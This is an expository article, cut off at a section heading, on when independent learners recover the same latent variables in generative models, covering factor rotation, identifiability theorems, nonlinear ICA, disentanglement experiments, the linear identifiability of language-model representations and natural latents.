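# Whether independent learners converge on the same latent concepts in generative models

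## Same predictions, different hidden variables

A generative model describes, in terms of probability, how data comes about. Most such models contain quantities that nobody measures. A model of exam marks may include students' abilities, and a model of photographs may include the position of a lamp. Statisticians call these quantities latent variables, or latents, and they call the quantities that a model has to account for observables. (Condensation, a theory discussed later, calls observables "givens" because a learner need not observe them directly.) Two learners can fit the same observables equally well with different latents. Statisticians, machine learning researchers and philosophers of science have all asked when independent learners must end up with the same latents, when they only tend to, and what would make one choice of latents better founded than another.

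Take a coin of unknown bias and flip it $n$ times. The flips $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are the observables, and the bias $\theta$, the chance of heads, is a latent. A latent variable model is a joint distribution over both:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n,\theta)=P(\theta)\prod_i P(x_i\mid\theta).$$

Averaging over $\theta$ gives the predictive distribution, which is a distribution over the flips alone. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, two flips come out heads-heads with probability 1/3, tails-tails with probability 1/3, and in each of the two mixed orders with probability 1/6. Real flips can provide evidence for or against these probabilities, but not about any part of the model that doesn't affect the probabilities.

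A second learner might not use a bias at all. It keeps a tally and, after $k$ heads in $n$ flips, gives the next flip a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of landing heads. The first flip therefore has a 1/2 chance of heads, and a second head after it has a 2/3 chance, so the probability of two heads in a row is 1/3. This matches the first learner's prediction, and the two learners also agree on every other sequence of any length. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes another mechanism. A computer draws a number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads when the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so $\mu=\sigma=1$ and $\mu=\sigma=2$ both give about 84%, and no number of flips can distinguish them. Hyvärinen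 and colleagues remark that it seems futile to interpret the estimated quantities of a model with this defect.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models $M^A$ and $M^B$ make the same predictions, so that $P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]$ for all $x$. Their latents $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$ may still have nothing visibly in common. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observables, which is a significant assumption. Wentworth and Lorell ask when, if ever, Alice can work out her latent from Bob's.

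### Four measures of information

To answer this question, we need to measure how much one variable determines another. Information theory provides four quantities for this, and we can illustrate all four with two flips of the coin above.

Entropy, $H(X)=-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$, is the average uncertainty about a variable $X$, in bits. A single flip of the unknown coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a flip of a fair coin. A flip of a coin known to land heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

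Conditional entropy, $H(Y\mid X)=\sum_x P(x)\,H(Y\mid X=x)$, is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. After one flip of the unknown coin, the next lands the same way with probability 2/3, so 0.918 bits of uncertainty about it remain.

Mutual information, $I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$, is the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $X$. Here it is 0.082 bits. One flip gives a little evidence about the next because both depend on the same unknown bias.

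Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from $P$ using a code designed for $Q$. Someone who assumed the coin was fair would give each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4 and would need 0.082 extra bits per pair of flips. This equals the mutual information between the two flips, because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that treats the two variables as independent.

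The most important case for comparing latents is $H(Y\mid X)=0$. Conditional entropy is an average of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Each possible value of $X$ then leaves exactly one possible value of $Y$, so $Y$ is a function of $X$, though the reverse need not hold. For example, the two flips determine the number of heads, but with probability 1/3 there is exactly one head, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about which flip it was. The conditional entropy of the flips given the number of heads is therefore 1/3 of a bit.

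A small conditional entropy makes $Y$ approximately a function of $X$. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves her only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, nearly all of it from coins that happen to be close to fair. (For continuous quantities the zero test breaks down, since their entropy can be negative. There "a function of" has to carry its plain meaning, one value of $Y$ for each value of $X$.)

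### The rotated Gaussian

The simplest serious case of disagreement is factor analysis, the standard statistical model for explaining many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. In this model

$$x = Az+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the list of observables, $z$ is a list of independent latents that each follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, $A$ is a matrix of loadings (how strongly each latent affects each observable), and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise.

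Now let $R$ be any rotation (a matrix with $RR^\top=I$), and suppose we replace $A$ by $AR$ and $z$ by $R^\top z$. The product stays the same, because $AR\,R^\top z=Az$. The new latents also have the same distribution as the old ones, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre. The predictive distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance is $AA^\top$ plus that of the noise. Since $(AR)(AR)^\top=AA^\top$, all the predictions stay the same, even though every latent may be different.

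Suppose Alice and Bob both model marks in three tests. Alice uses two latents, verbal ability and mathematical ability. Bob's latents are hers rotated by 45 degrees, $(\text{verbal}+\text{maths})/\sqrt2$ and $(\text{maths}-\text{verbal})/\sqrt2$, and he calls them general ability and mathematical tilt.

| Test | Alice: verbal | Alice: maths | Bob: general | Bob: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
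| Algebra | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Word problems | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Alice gives one pupil a verbal ability of 2 and a mathematical ability of 0, while Bob gives the same pupil a general ability of 1.41 and a tilt of −1.41. Both predict scores of 2 in vocabulary, 0 in algebra and 2 in word problems. They would agree on the predicted scores of every pupil and on every correlation between tests, but they could still disagree about whether general ability exists.

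Hyvärinen and colleagues use a rough count to explain why more data cannot help. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian completely. With $n$ observables and $n$ latents, there are about $n^2/2$ distinct covariances, which give too few equations to solve for the $n^2$ unknown loadings.

How much the latents can change without affecting the predictions depends on what the learner has assumed about them. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, point out that factor analysis permits rotation but not stretching, because a stretched standard Gaussian is no longer standard. The latents don't have to be Gaussian for rotation to be possible. In *Factor-Assisted Density Estimation* (2026), they may have a lopsided distribution with several peaks, and rotating them still leaves the predictions unchanged if the learner may rotate that distribution along with the loadings.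 *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) confirms that rotation remains possible even when the latents' mean and covariance are fixed, and no procedure that works from data alone can tell the rotated versions apart. Assuming one particular distribution can rule out such rotations. The factors in *A binary factor model* (2026) follow a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over shares that add up to one, and after a general rotation they no longer follow that distribution.

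Two learners who agree on a rotation, and on every other number in the model, can still have different latents. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) distinguishes this older problem, called factor indeterminacy, from rotation. With $p$ tests and $m$ factors there are $m+p$ hidden quantities, counting a noise term for each test, but only $p$ marks from which to recover them. Suppose three tests measure a single ability, each with noise variance equal to the ability's variance. Alice's latent is then the sum of a part $\hat z$ that the marks determine and a remainder $u$ that is independent of the marks. If Bob's latent is $\hat z-u$, it has the same distribution as Alice's and the same relation to every mark, but the two latents correlate at only 0.5. In general the correlation is $2\rho^2-1$, where $\rho^2$ is the share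 of the latent's variance that the marks determine. Nine such tests would raise it to 0.8 and ninety-nine to 0.98.

Psychologists have argued about this problem since the 1920s. As Peeters recounts, Charles Spearman inferred a general intelligence factor, $g$, from school marks, and a reviewer of his 1927 book noticed that several different constructed variables could all serve as $g$. In the 1930s Piaggio showed that the indeterminate part of $g$ vanishes as the number of tests grows without limit. Bartholomew later argued that the indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about a hidden value, which statisticians should simply report. Peeters replies that this reframes the problem without solving it. Piaggio's result matters more than this dispute for comparing two learners, because the more observables a latent affects, the less two versions of it can differ.

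### Quine's underdetermination

The best-known form of the general worry comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine (1975), who considered in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* the thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that fits all the same observations, contradicts it, and is more than the same theory in other words. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, quotes Quine's example of a rival that fails the last condition. Swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics text produces a new text that contradicts the old one and predicts exactly the same observations, but the person in the street would rightly say that only the terminology has changed. Quine therefore asked for rivals that no "reconstrual of predicates" could reconcile, meaning that no substitution of one theory's expressions for the other's terms would make the two logically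 equivalent. He left open whether our system of the world has such rivals.

Johannesson proves that such rivals exist for every consistent theory that has axioms a computer could list and postulates infinitely many theoretical entities. He renames the theory's terms, adds a fresh copy of arithmetic, and then adds a sentence stating that the enlarged theory is consistent. By a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the original theory cannot interpret the resulting rival. Johannesson grants that the added arithmetic makes no observable difference, but he shows how to rewrite the rival so that nobody can simply remove the addition. This answers Quine's question for those theories, but it gives little reason to expect that two scientists, or two neural networks, would ever differ in this way.

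By Quine's standard, the two models of the exam marks are hardly rivals, because replacing "general ability" in Bob's model with "$(\text{verbal}+\text{maths})/\sqrt2$", and making the corresponding substitution for tilt, turns it into Alice's. Alice and Bob still disagree about which quantities are the units that deserve their own names, and this matters a lot to anyone who wants to read concepts off a model one at a time.

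### Grades of sameness

So whether Alice and Bob have "the same" latents depends on how much the two sets can differ and still count as the same. Researchers use several standards, which range roughly from strict to loose.

**Relabelling and rescaling.** Bob may list his latents in a different order and measure them in different units, but they must otherwise match. Linear independent component analysis, which recovers separate signals from linear mixtures of them, meets this standard. A theorem in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, then once the data have been standardised, the only rotations that keep the recovered components independent are those that reorder the sources or flip their signs. In general, only order and scale remain undetermined. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that users seldom mind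 this ambiguity. A slightly looser standard in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) also allows each latent to be rescaled by its own nonlinear function.

**An invertible linear map** relates Alice's exam latents to Bob's, so they meet this standard. They fail the stricter one because each of Bob's latents is a mixture of both of Alice's. Changing one latent while holding the other fixed therefore has different effects in the two models. Raising Alice's verbal ability by one unit adds 1 to the vocabulary mark and nothing to the algebra mark, while raising Bob's general ability by one unit adds 0.71 to both.

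Suppose Alice describes the coin by its bias $\theta$ and Bob by the log-odds, $\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. Each number determines the other, but the relationship isn't linear. Raising the bias from 0.5 to 0.9 raises Bob's latent by 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 raises his latent by 2.4, even though the second change in bias is less than a quarter as large. A researcher who looked only for linear relations would underestimate how well Alice and Bob agree.

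**One latent can be a function of another without the reverse being true.** Suppose Bob thinks in terms of the computer-simulated coin and is unsure of both $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the pair is a latent for him. Alice's bias is a function of his pair, but his pair is not a function of her bias, since a bias of 84% fits $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and infinitely many other pairs. Bob's model therefore includes a distinction that doesn't affect any flip, and Alice can translate from his model while he cannot fully translate from hers. Quine's own criterion is similarly asymmetric. Johannesson shows that one theory can be reconcilable with a second even when the second is not reconcilable with the first.

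Two models' sets of latents can determine each other even when no individual latent in one model corresponds to any in the other. Suppose the data depend on three hidden, independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Alice uses these bits as her latents. Bob uses three parities: whether $a$ and $b$ differ, whether $b$ and $c$ differ, and whether the number of ones among all three is odd. Alice's three latents together determine Bob's, and his determine hers, but the mutual information between any one of her latents and any one of his is zero.

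The same thing happens in less contrived cases. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Sam Eisenstat, who developed the theory of condensation, considers a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step. A learner can summarise the walk by its positions at a few chosen moments, then at moments between those, and so on. Another learner who picks different moments gets different latents, with no natural pairing between the two lists. Even so, a few latents from one list nearly determine any latent from the other. Suppose Alice records the position at step 50 and Bob records the positions at steps 48 and 52. If both of Bob's positions are 10, Alice's is 10 with probability 2/3 and 8 or 12 with probability 1/6 each. Eisenstat suggests that such few-to-one relations may be the best one can hope for in data of this kind, but leaves the question open.

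**Similar distances between data points.** This criterion requires only that points close together for Alice also be close together for Bob, without matching their individual latents. Suppose both describe positions along a road. Alice rounds down to a multiple of ten kilometres and keeps the remainder as a second latent, while Bob rounds to the nearest multiple of ten and keeps the offset. Both can recover the exact position, so their predictions agree. Kilometres 44 and 46 both round to 40 for Alice, but to 40 and 50 for Bob. Kilometres 46 and 54 both round to 50 for Bob, but to 40 and 50 for Alice. Neither rounded value is therefore a function of the other. But the distance between the rounded values of any two points differs by at most ten kilometres between the two schemes, which is small compared with the distance between towns at opposite ends of a long road.

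These standards cannot all be ranked by strictness. If Bob measures one of his latents in units a thousand times smaller, he still agrees with Alice up to rescaling, but his distances are very different from hers. A rotation preserves every distance but mixes the individual latents. Xi and Bloem-Reddy conclude that how much sameness a user needs should depend on the purpose. A task is safe if it gives the same result for every version of the latents that the data allow. Under rotation, grouping pupils by the distance between their ability profiles is safe, but generating imaginary pupils by raising one latent is not.

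### Predictions, latents and objectivity

Two learners agree on predictions when their predictive distributions match, whether or not they use the same latents. In the exam marks example, they make the same predictions with different latents. Learners who share a latent can also make different predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob both describe a coin by its bias, but Alice starts with all biases equally likely and Bob starts with a strong belief that coins are nearly fair. Once they have seen the first flip, they assign different probabilities to the second.

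Agreement between learners does not show that the factors they find are objective. Statisticians who want a unique answer from factor analysis often add a rule that picks out one rotation. A common rule, mentioned by Peeters, requires a certain matrix built from the loadings and the noise to be diagonal, with its entries in order. Two programs that follow this rule will return the same factors, apart from a possible change of sign, because their programmers adopted the same convention. A different shared convention would have produced equally firm agreement on other factors.

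Objectivity could also require that the latents be the true ones, those that generated the data. Xi and Bloem-Reddy observe that this presupposes a philosophical position, on which the latents are real and the model contains the true distribution. If the data cannot identify the model, it also requires untestable assumptions. Wentworth and Lorell propose a standard that needs less metaphysics. They look for latents that one learner, Alice, could recover from the latents of another, Bob, whichever ones he had chosen, as long as his account for all the dependence between the observables. On this view, a latent is objective to the extent that very different learners would all have to encode it, so the strength of the standard depends on how mild the conditions on those learners are.

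Wentworth and Lorell also believe that learners usually converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do unless they already divided up the world much as their parents do. Researchers find interpretable structure inside neural networks, and engineers can merge one network with another. This is respectable evidence that learners often agree, but weaker evidence that the concepts are objective, because few of these learners are independent. Parents and babies have the same kind of brain, language models learn from text that people wrote, and the networks that engineers merge are commonly variants of the same original network.

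## Identifiability: assumptions under which the data fix the latents

No exam mark could decide between Alice's two abilities and Bob's rotated versions of them, because factor analysis allows both. Under a more restrictive class of models, one of the two might drop out. A class of models is identifiable in the strictest sense if two models in it never make the same predictions unless they are the same model. Almost no useful class passes this test, since a learner can always list its latents in a different order. Khemakhem and colleagues, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, therefore define identifiability relative to an equivalence relation $\sim$, a rule for which models count as the same. A class is identifiable up to $\sim$ if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in it,

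$$p_\theta(x)=p_{\theta'}(x)\ \text{for all } x\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\theta\sim\theta'.$$

In most theorems, $\theta\sim\theta'$ means that some map from a stated family turns the latents of one model into those of the other. For factor analysis, the family contains every rotation, but for linear independent component analysis it contains only changes of order and scale. If the family contained every invertible function, equivalence would guarantee only that the two sets of latents carry the same information. In models built from neural networks, $\theta$ stands for the functions the networks compute rather than their weights, because many settings of the weights give the same function.

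### Why independence is not enough

Linear independent component analysis works because it assumes the sources mix linearly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the mixing can be any nonlinear function, the independence of the sources no longer determines what they are. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result about disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). A disentangled model has a separate latent for each factor that varies in the data, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. Researchers had hoped that networks could learn such latents from unlabeled pictures.

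Suppose a model has at least two independent latents $z$ with a probability density. Locatello and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though every component of $f(z)$ depends on every component of $z$.

1. Replace each latent by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value that a standard Gaussian takes at that percentile.
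3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables, using a matrix with no zero entries. They remain independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose the latents are brightness and size, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a picture has brightness 0.5 and size 0.9. Converting these to standard Gaussian values gives 0 and 1.28. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting these back gives new latents of 0.82 and 0.82. If only the object's size changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, both new latents fall to 0.5.

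A second learner can use these mixed latents and still make the same predictions as the first. Its decoder, the part of the model that turns latents into pictures, undoes $f$ and then applies the first learner's decoder. So the problem with the rotated Gaussian affects any independent latents with a density, if the decoder can be nonlinear. A linear decoder could not undo the warping in steps 1 and 2, which is why linear independent component analysis avoids the problem. Locatello and colleagues prove this only for independent latents. Khemakhem and colleagues show that allowing dependence between the latents doesn't help, as long as their distribution is the same for every data point.

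Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement needs inductive biases, which are assumptions or preferences that favour some models over others that fit equally well. The learner needs a bias to settle on particular latents, and those latents are the true ones only if the data suit the bias. Learners with a strong enough shared bias, such as the same rule for choosing a rotation in factor analysis, would agree even if their latents were not the true ones.

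### The experiment with 12,000 models

The theorem leaves open whether ordinary training favours good latents anyway. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each picture into a few latents (ten in this case) and the other reconstructs the picture from them. Each kind adds its own penalty to the training objective to encourage separate latents. The team trained each kind at six penalty strengths on seven datasets of mostly synthetic pictures with known factors, using 50 seeds (the random numbers that set a run's starting weights and data order) for each combination. This produced more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture. The team scored every model on six measures of how well its latents separated the known factors.

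On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Objective and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a model with a badly chosen penalty strength outscored one with a well-chosen strength because it had a better seed.

The team also tried to pick good settings in advance. Settings that had done well on one seed beat or matched a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on a new seed with the same dataset and measure. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure changed too. They found no score a learner could compute without labels that reliably distinguished good runs from bad ones.

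These scores compare each run with the true factors, not with other runs, so they are only indirect evidence about convergence. If two runs have clearly different scores, their latents must differ by more than a change of order. But two runs with equal scores may also have different latents, so the spread in scores probably understates the disagreement. This is good evidence that such autoencoders do not converge on their own, though it comes from small networks and toy pictures. In the longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the measures also sometimes disagree about which models are disentangled.

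### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

**An additional observed variable.** Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the learner also observes a variable $u$, such as a class label or the time of a measurement, and that the latents are independent of one another given $u$. The distribution of the latents must also change with $u$.

In the exam example, let $u$ be the pupil's school. In the first school, verbal ability has a variance of 4 and mathematical ability a variance of 1. In the second, the variances are swapped. Alice's latents are independent within each school. Bob's general ability and tilt have a correlation of −0.6 in the first school and 0.6 in the second, which violates the assumption and rules out his model. But if the schools differed only in their average abilities, with every variance equal to 1, Bob's latents would be independent within both schools and the data could not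 rule them out.

The general theorem covers nonlinear decoders. It requires that two different settings of the latents never produce the same observation, apart from noise. It also requires each latent's distribution to belong to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians. A distribution in such a family depends on $u$ through $k$ parameters, each paired with a function of the latent called a sufficient statistic. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, $k=2$ and the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$. With $n$ latents, the learner needs $nk+1$ values of $u$ at which the parameters differ in linearly independent ways, so two abilities of this kind would need five schools. If $T(z)$ lists all the statistics, any two models that make the same predictions then satisfy

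$$T(z)=A\,T'(z')+c$$

for some invertible matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$. When $k\ge2$ and the functions are smooth enough, the family shrinks further. Each latent in one model then corresponds to a single latent in the other, up to a rescaling that may be nonlinear. Gaussians whose means alone change are again an exception, and for them the linear mixing cannot be removed.

Khemakhem and colleagues turned the theorem into a method called iVAE (identifiable variational autoencoder) and tested it on artificial data with five sources and 40 values of $u$. After matching each learned latent to a source, they found an average correlation above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two disentangling variants did much worse. The data met the assumptions by design, so the result shows that the method can work when the theorem applies. They also claimed in the published paper that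 the theorem covers discrete observables, but withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. Text consists of discrete symbols, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

**Diversity across classes.** Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, also use class labels but do not assume exponential families. They assume that a smooth, invertible function turns concepts into observables, that the class-dependent concepts are independent of one another given the class, and that each class involves only some of the concepts. The learned model must also have no more links between classes and concepts than the true model.

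In their example, sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates the shark's own concepts from "ocean" and "shell", but it doesn't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because the two always occur together. Separating them requires another class that has only one of them. If the classes are diverse enough, all the concepts that vary between classes become identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

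**Limited interaction in the decoder.** A learner can also restrict how concepts combine to produce the data. Suppose a picture contains two balls that never overlap, so each pixel depends on at most one ball. Changing a latent that mixed the two balls' positions would move both balls, and so change pixels in different parts of the picture. A rule that each pixel may depend on only one group of latents excludes such mixing. The rule still allows mixing within one ball, because any invertible recombination of that ball's position and size also obeys it. The data therefore fix the latents only up to changes within each object and changes in the order of the objects.

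Zheng and colleagues note that earlier theorems about objects in pictures assumed either that objects do not hide one another or that their contributions add up. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) unifies such results by classifying decoders by the order of interaction they allow between concepts, and derives disentanglement from limits on that order. These limits are plausible for separate objects but less so for concepts like lighting, which affects how everything in the picture looks.

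**Concepts as linear subspaces.** *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) seeks to recover only the concepts that people could interpret, rather than every latent. Fixing the value of such a concept fixes certain weighted sums of the latents and leaves the others free, so the points that share a value form a flat subspace. The paper proves that sufficiently diverse data determine these concepts, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a family of linear maps. The theory treats text as a continuous quantity and requires an invertible map from latents to data, both awkward assumptions for language.

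### Next-token predictors

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Most language models do this in the same mathematical form. A network turns the context $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, called its representation. Every possible next token $y$ has its own list $g(y)$, and the model's prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

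Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two models of this form make the same predictions, then $f'(x)=Af(x)$ for a single invertible matrix $A$ that works for every context. The proof is short. Dividing the probability of one token by that of another cancels the denominator, so equal predictions imply

$$\big(g'(y_a)-g'(y_b)\big)^\top f'(x)=\big(g(y_a)-g(y_b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

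Each pair of tokens gives one such linear equation. With $M$ pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in both models, we can solve for $f'$ in terms of $f$. The diversity condition is that such pairs exist.

Suppose Alice's network has two dimensions and three tokens, with vectors (0,0) for "cat", (1,0) for "dog" and (0,1) for "fish". In a context that she represents as (2,1), the three tokens have probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%. Bob uses (0,0), (1,1) and (0,1) for the same tokens. Once he has chosen these vectors, he can match her predictions only by representing this context as (1,1) and, in general, Alice's $(a,b)$ as $(a-b,\,b)$.

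This theorem is about the learners' representations instead of the latents. It relates the two learners only to each other, without assuming that any particular concepts generated the text. The family of allowed transformations is wider than in factor analysis because $A$ can stretch as well as rotate, so distances between contexts may differ between the two models. Anything a linear classifier can read from one representation it can also read from the other, but the theorem gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to match.

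Roeder and colleagues first tested the result on a classification task with 18 classes. They generated the labels with a network of the same architecture as the learners, so the learners could in principle fit the data perfectly. Two networks with different starting weights became almost perfectly linearly related after about 4,000 training steps. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, linear similarity grew with the amount of data and network size.

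They also compared four published versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers, where the theorem applies, were more similar than the earlier ones. The four versions have representations of different sizes, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover this comparison. OpenAI developed all four and gave them mostly the same design, which would tend to make them similar whether or not the theorem applied.

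### From representations to concepts

Neither Roeder's theorem nor these experiments show that the representation has anything to do with concepts that a person would recognise. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to supply this link. They assume that discrete concepts $c$, such as topic, tense or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token, and that the two are independent given the concepts. Concepts may depend on one another in any way. Under further conditions, the representation is approximately

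$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b,$$

where the list contains one entry for every possible combination of concept values. The representation is thus a linear mixture of log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities that a perfectly informed reader would assign to each combination after reading the context.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any combination $c$ that could have produced the text,

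$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y\mid c)+\log p(c\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Liu and colleagues average this over $c$ with weights $p(c\mid y)$. The first term on the right then depends only on the token, and the second becomes a weighted sum of log-posteriors. Subtracting the equation for a reference token and inverting the matrix of token vectors, as in Roeder's proof, gives the formula above plus an error from the last term. The remaining conditions are meant to keep this error small.

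The result is limited because $A$ is usually far from invertible. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, while a representation has at most thousands of dimensions. The log-posteriors therefore can't be recovered from the representation, even though they determine it. Two learners could agree on everything in the formula, and that still wouldn't identify which concepts it contains.

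In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reduce the size of the problem by expressing the representation, under slightly different conditions, as a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of individual concepts. A hundred yes-or-no concepts then contribute only 200 numbers. They acknowledge that separating the mixture is still ill-posed, since many sets of components produce the same representations. To choose among these sets, they add a sparsity prior, which assumes that only a few concepts are active in any one context. Results from sparse dictionary theory show that sparsity can make the components unique under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that language models meet those conditions.

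In tests on models from three families, the method's best-matching components correlated at about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned features, reached about 0.60 to 0.70. The comparison used only 27 concepts. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the method often did better, but not by a statistically significant margin.

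### Does real text meet the conditions?

The diversity condition is the easiest to accept. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, it requires 769 tokens with suitably different vectors, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Roeder and colleagues argue that randomly initialised token vectors are almost never exactly linearly dependent. But they can be nearly dependent, and inverting the matrix built from them then greatly magnifies any small difference between two models' predictions.

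The condition that the text nearly determines the concepts is much harder to meet. *Concept Component Analysis* requires the conditional entropy $H(z\mid x)$ of the concepts $z$ given the context $x$ to be close to zero. This relaxes the usual assumption that the text determines the concepts exactly, but it is still very demanding. If there are 100 independent yes-or-no concepts and a reader can be 99% sure of each, about eight bits of uncertainty remain, and the most likely combination is right only 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a speaker's intent or tone may never show in the words. A longer context should help, and in their simulations linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew, but many real contexts are short.

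Both theorems also limit how much the choice of a single token can shift the probabilities of the concepts. The limit applies to the tokens used in the proof and tightens as the remaining uncertainty shrinks. Liu and colleagues justify this limit by arguing that each token involves only a few concepts, but a single concept can violate it. If "le" makes it 99% likely that a text is in French and "the" makes it 1% likely, then the total variation distance between the two distributions over concepts (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at least 0.98. The condition requires a value near zero. The proof could use other tokens, but if a direction of the network's representation encodes language, some of the chosen tokens have to differ in language.

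Since no one knows the true concepts behind real text, Liu and colleagues could test the theorem only through its consequences. For each of 27 concepts, they took pairs of examples that differ only in that concept and computed the direction in the representation that separates the two examples in a pair. They then trained a linear classifier for each concept, and it lined up much more closely with that concept's direction than with the others. This result fits the theorem but supports it only weakly, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs that defined the directions, and unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. The theorem may describe some clear-cut concepts in long contexts fairly well, but nothing so far shows that it holds for language in general.

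### When the learners do not share a class of models

The main objection to all these theorems is that they compare two models from the same class. As Xi and Bloem-Reddy noted, any claim that the models have found the true latents also assumes that the class contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, two learners may reach different imperfect fits, and their predictions will then not be equal, as the theorems require. In practice, we rarely know that two learners share a class, let alone that it contains the true distribution.

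One reply to the objection is that modern model classes are very flexible. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that exponential families can approximate any distribution if they have enough statistics, and neural networks can approximate almost any decoder. This answers only part of the objection, because the latents are unique only under the restrictions. If the true latents are not independent given the school, a flexible network does not make them so. And if the learner drops such restrictions altogether, Locatello's theorem shows that the data no longer fix the latents.

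Most identifiability theorems require their conditions to hold for every concept and guarantee nothing if they fail for one. Zheng and colleagues prove that the concepts for which the classes are diverse enough can still be separated, even if others remain mixed. This makes the result more useful for messy data, though it still assumes that both learners use the same class labels and an invertible decoder.

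Roeder's theorem avoids the question of the true generator, since it requires only that the models make equal predictions and share a common form of output. It is probably the most convincing reply about agreement, because most language models have that form. However, it establishes only that representations of the same size are linearly related, not whether either reflects the world.

Assumptions of this kind also differ from the conventions statisticians use to pick one rotation in factor analysis, because data can provide evidence against the assumptions but not against the conventions. Suppose we ignore noise and look for two abilities that combine linearly to give two exam marks and are independent within every school. Such abilities always exist with two schools but usually don't with three, so finding them with three is some evidence that the assumption is right. But other assumptions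 may be just as reasonable. If Alice looks for latents that are independent within each school and Bob looks for latents that are independent within each age group, both may find them and predict the marks equally well. Each would have a theorem showing that their own latents are unique, but neither theorem would relate Alice's latents to Bob's.

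## Natural latents: when one agent's latent must be a function of another's

Wentworth and Lorell let Alice and Bob use different classes of models. Bob may use any latent that accounts for all the dependence between two parts of the data, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants a latent that is a function of Bob's, no matter which one he uses.

The two agents must still split the data into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way, an assumption that a later section examines. They must also give $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same joint distribution, but they may disagree about everything else in the world. Neither model has to be true, because the conditions below concern only what each agent's own model implies.

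### Mediation and redundancy

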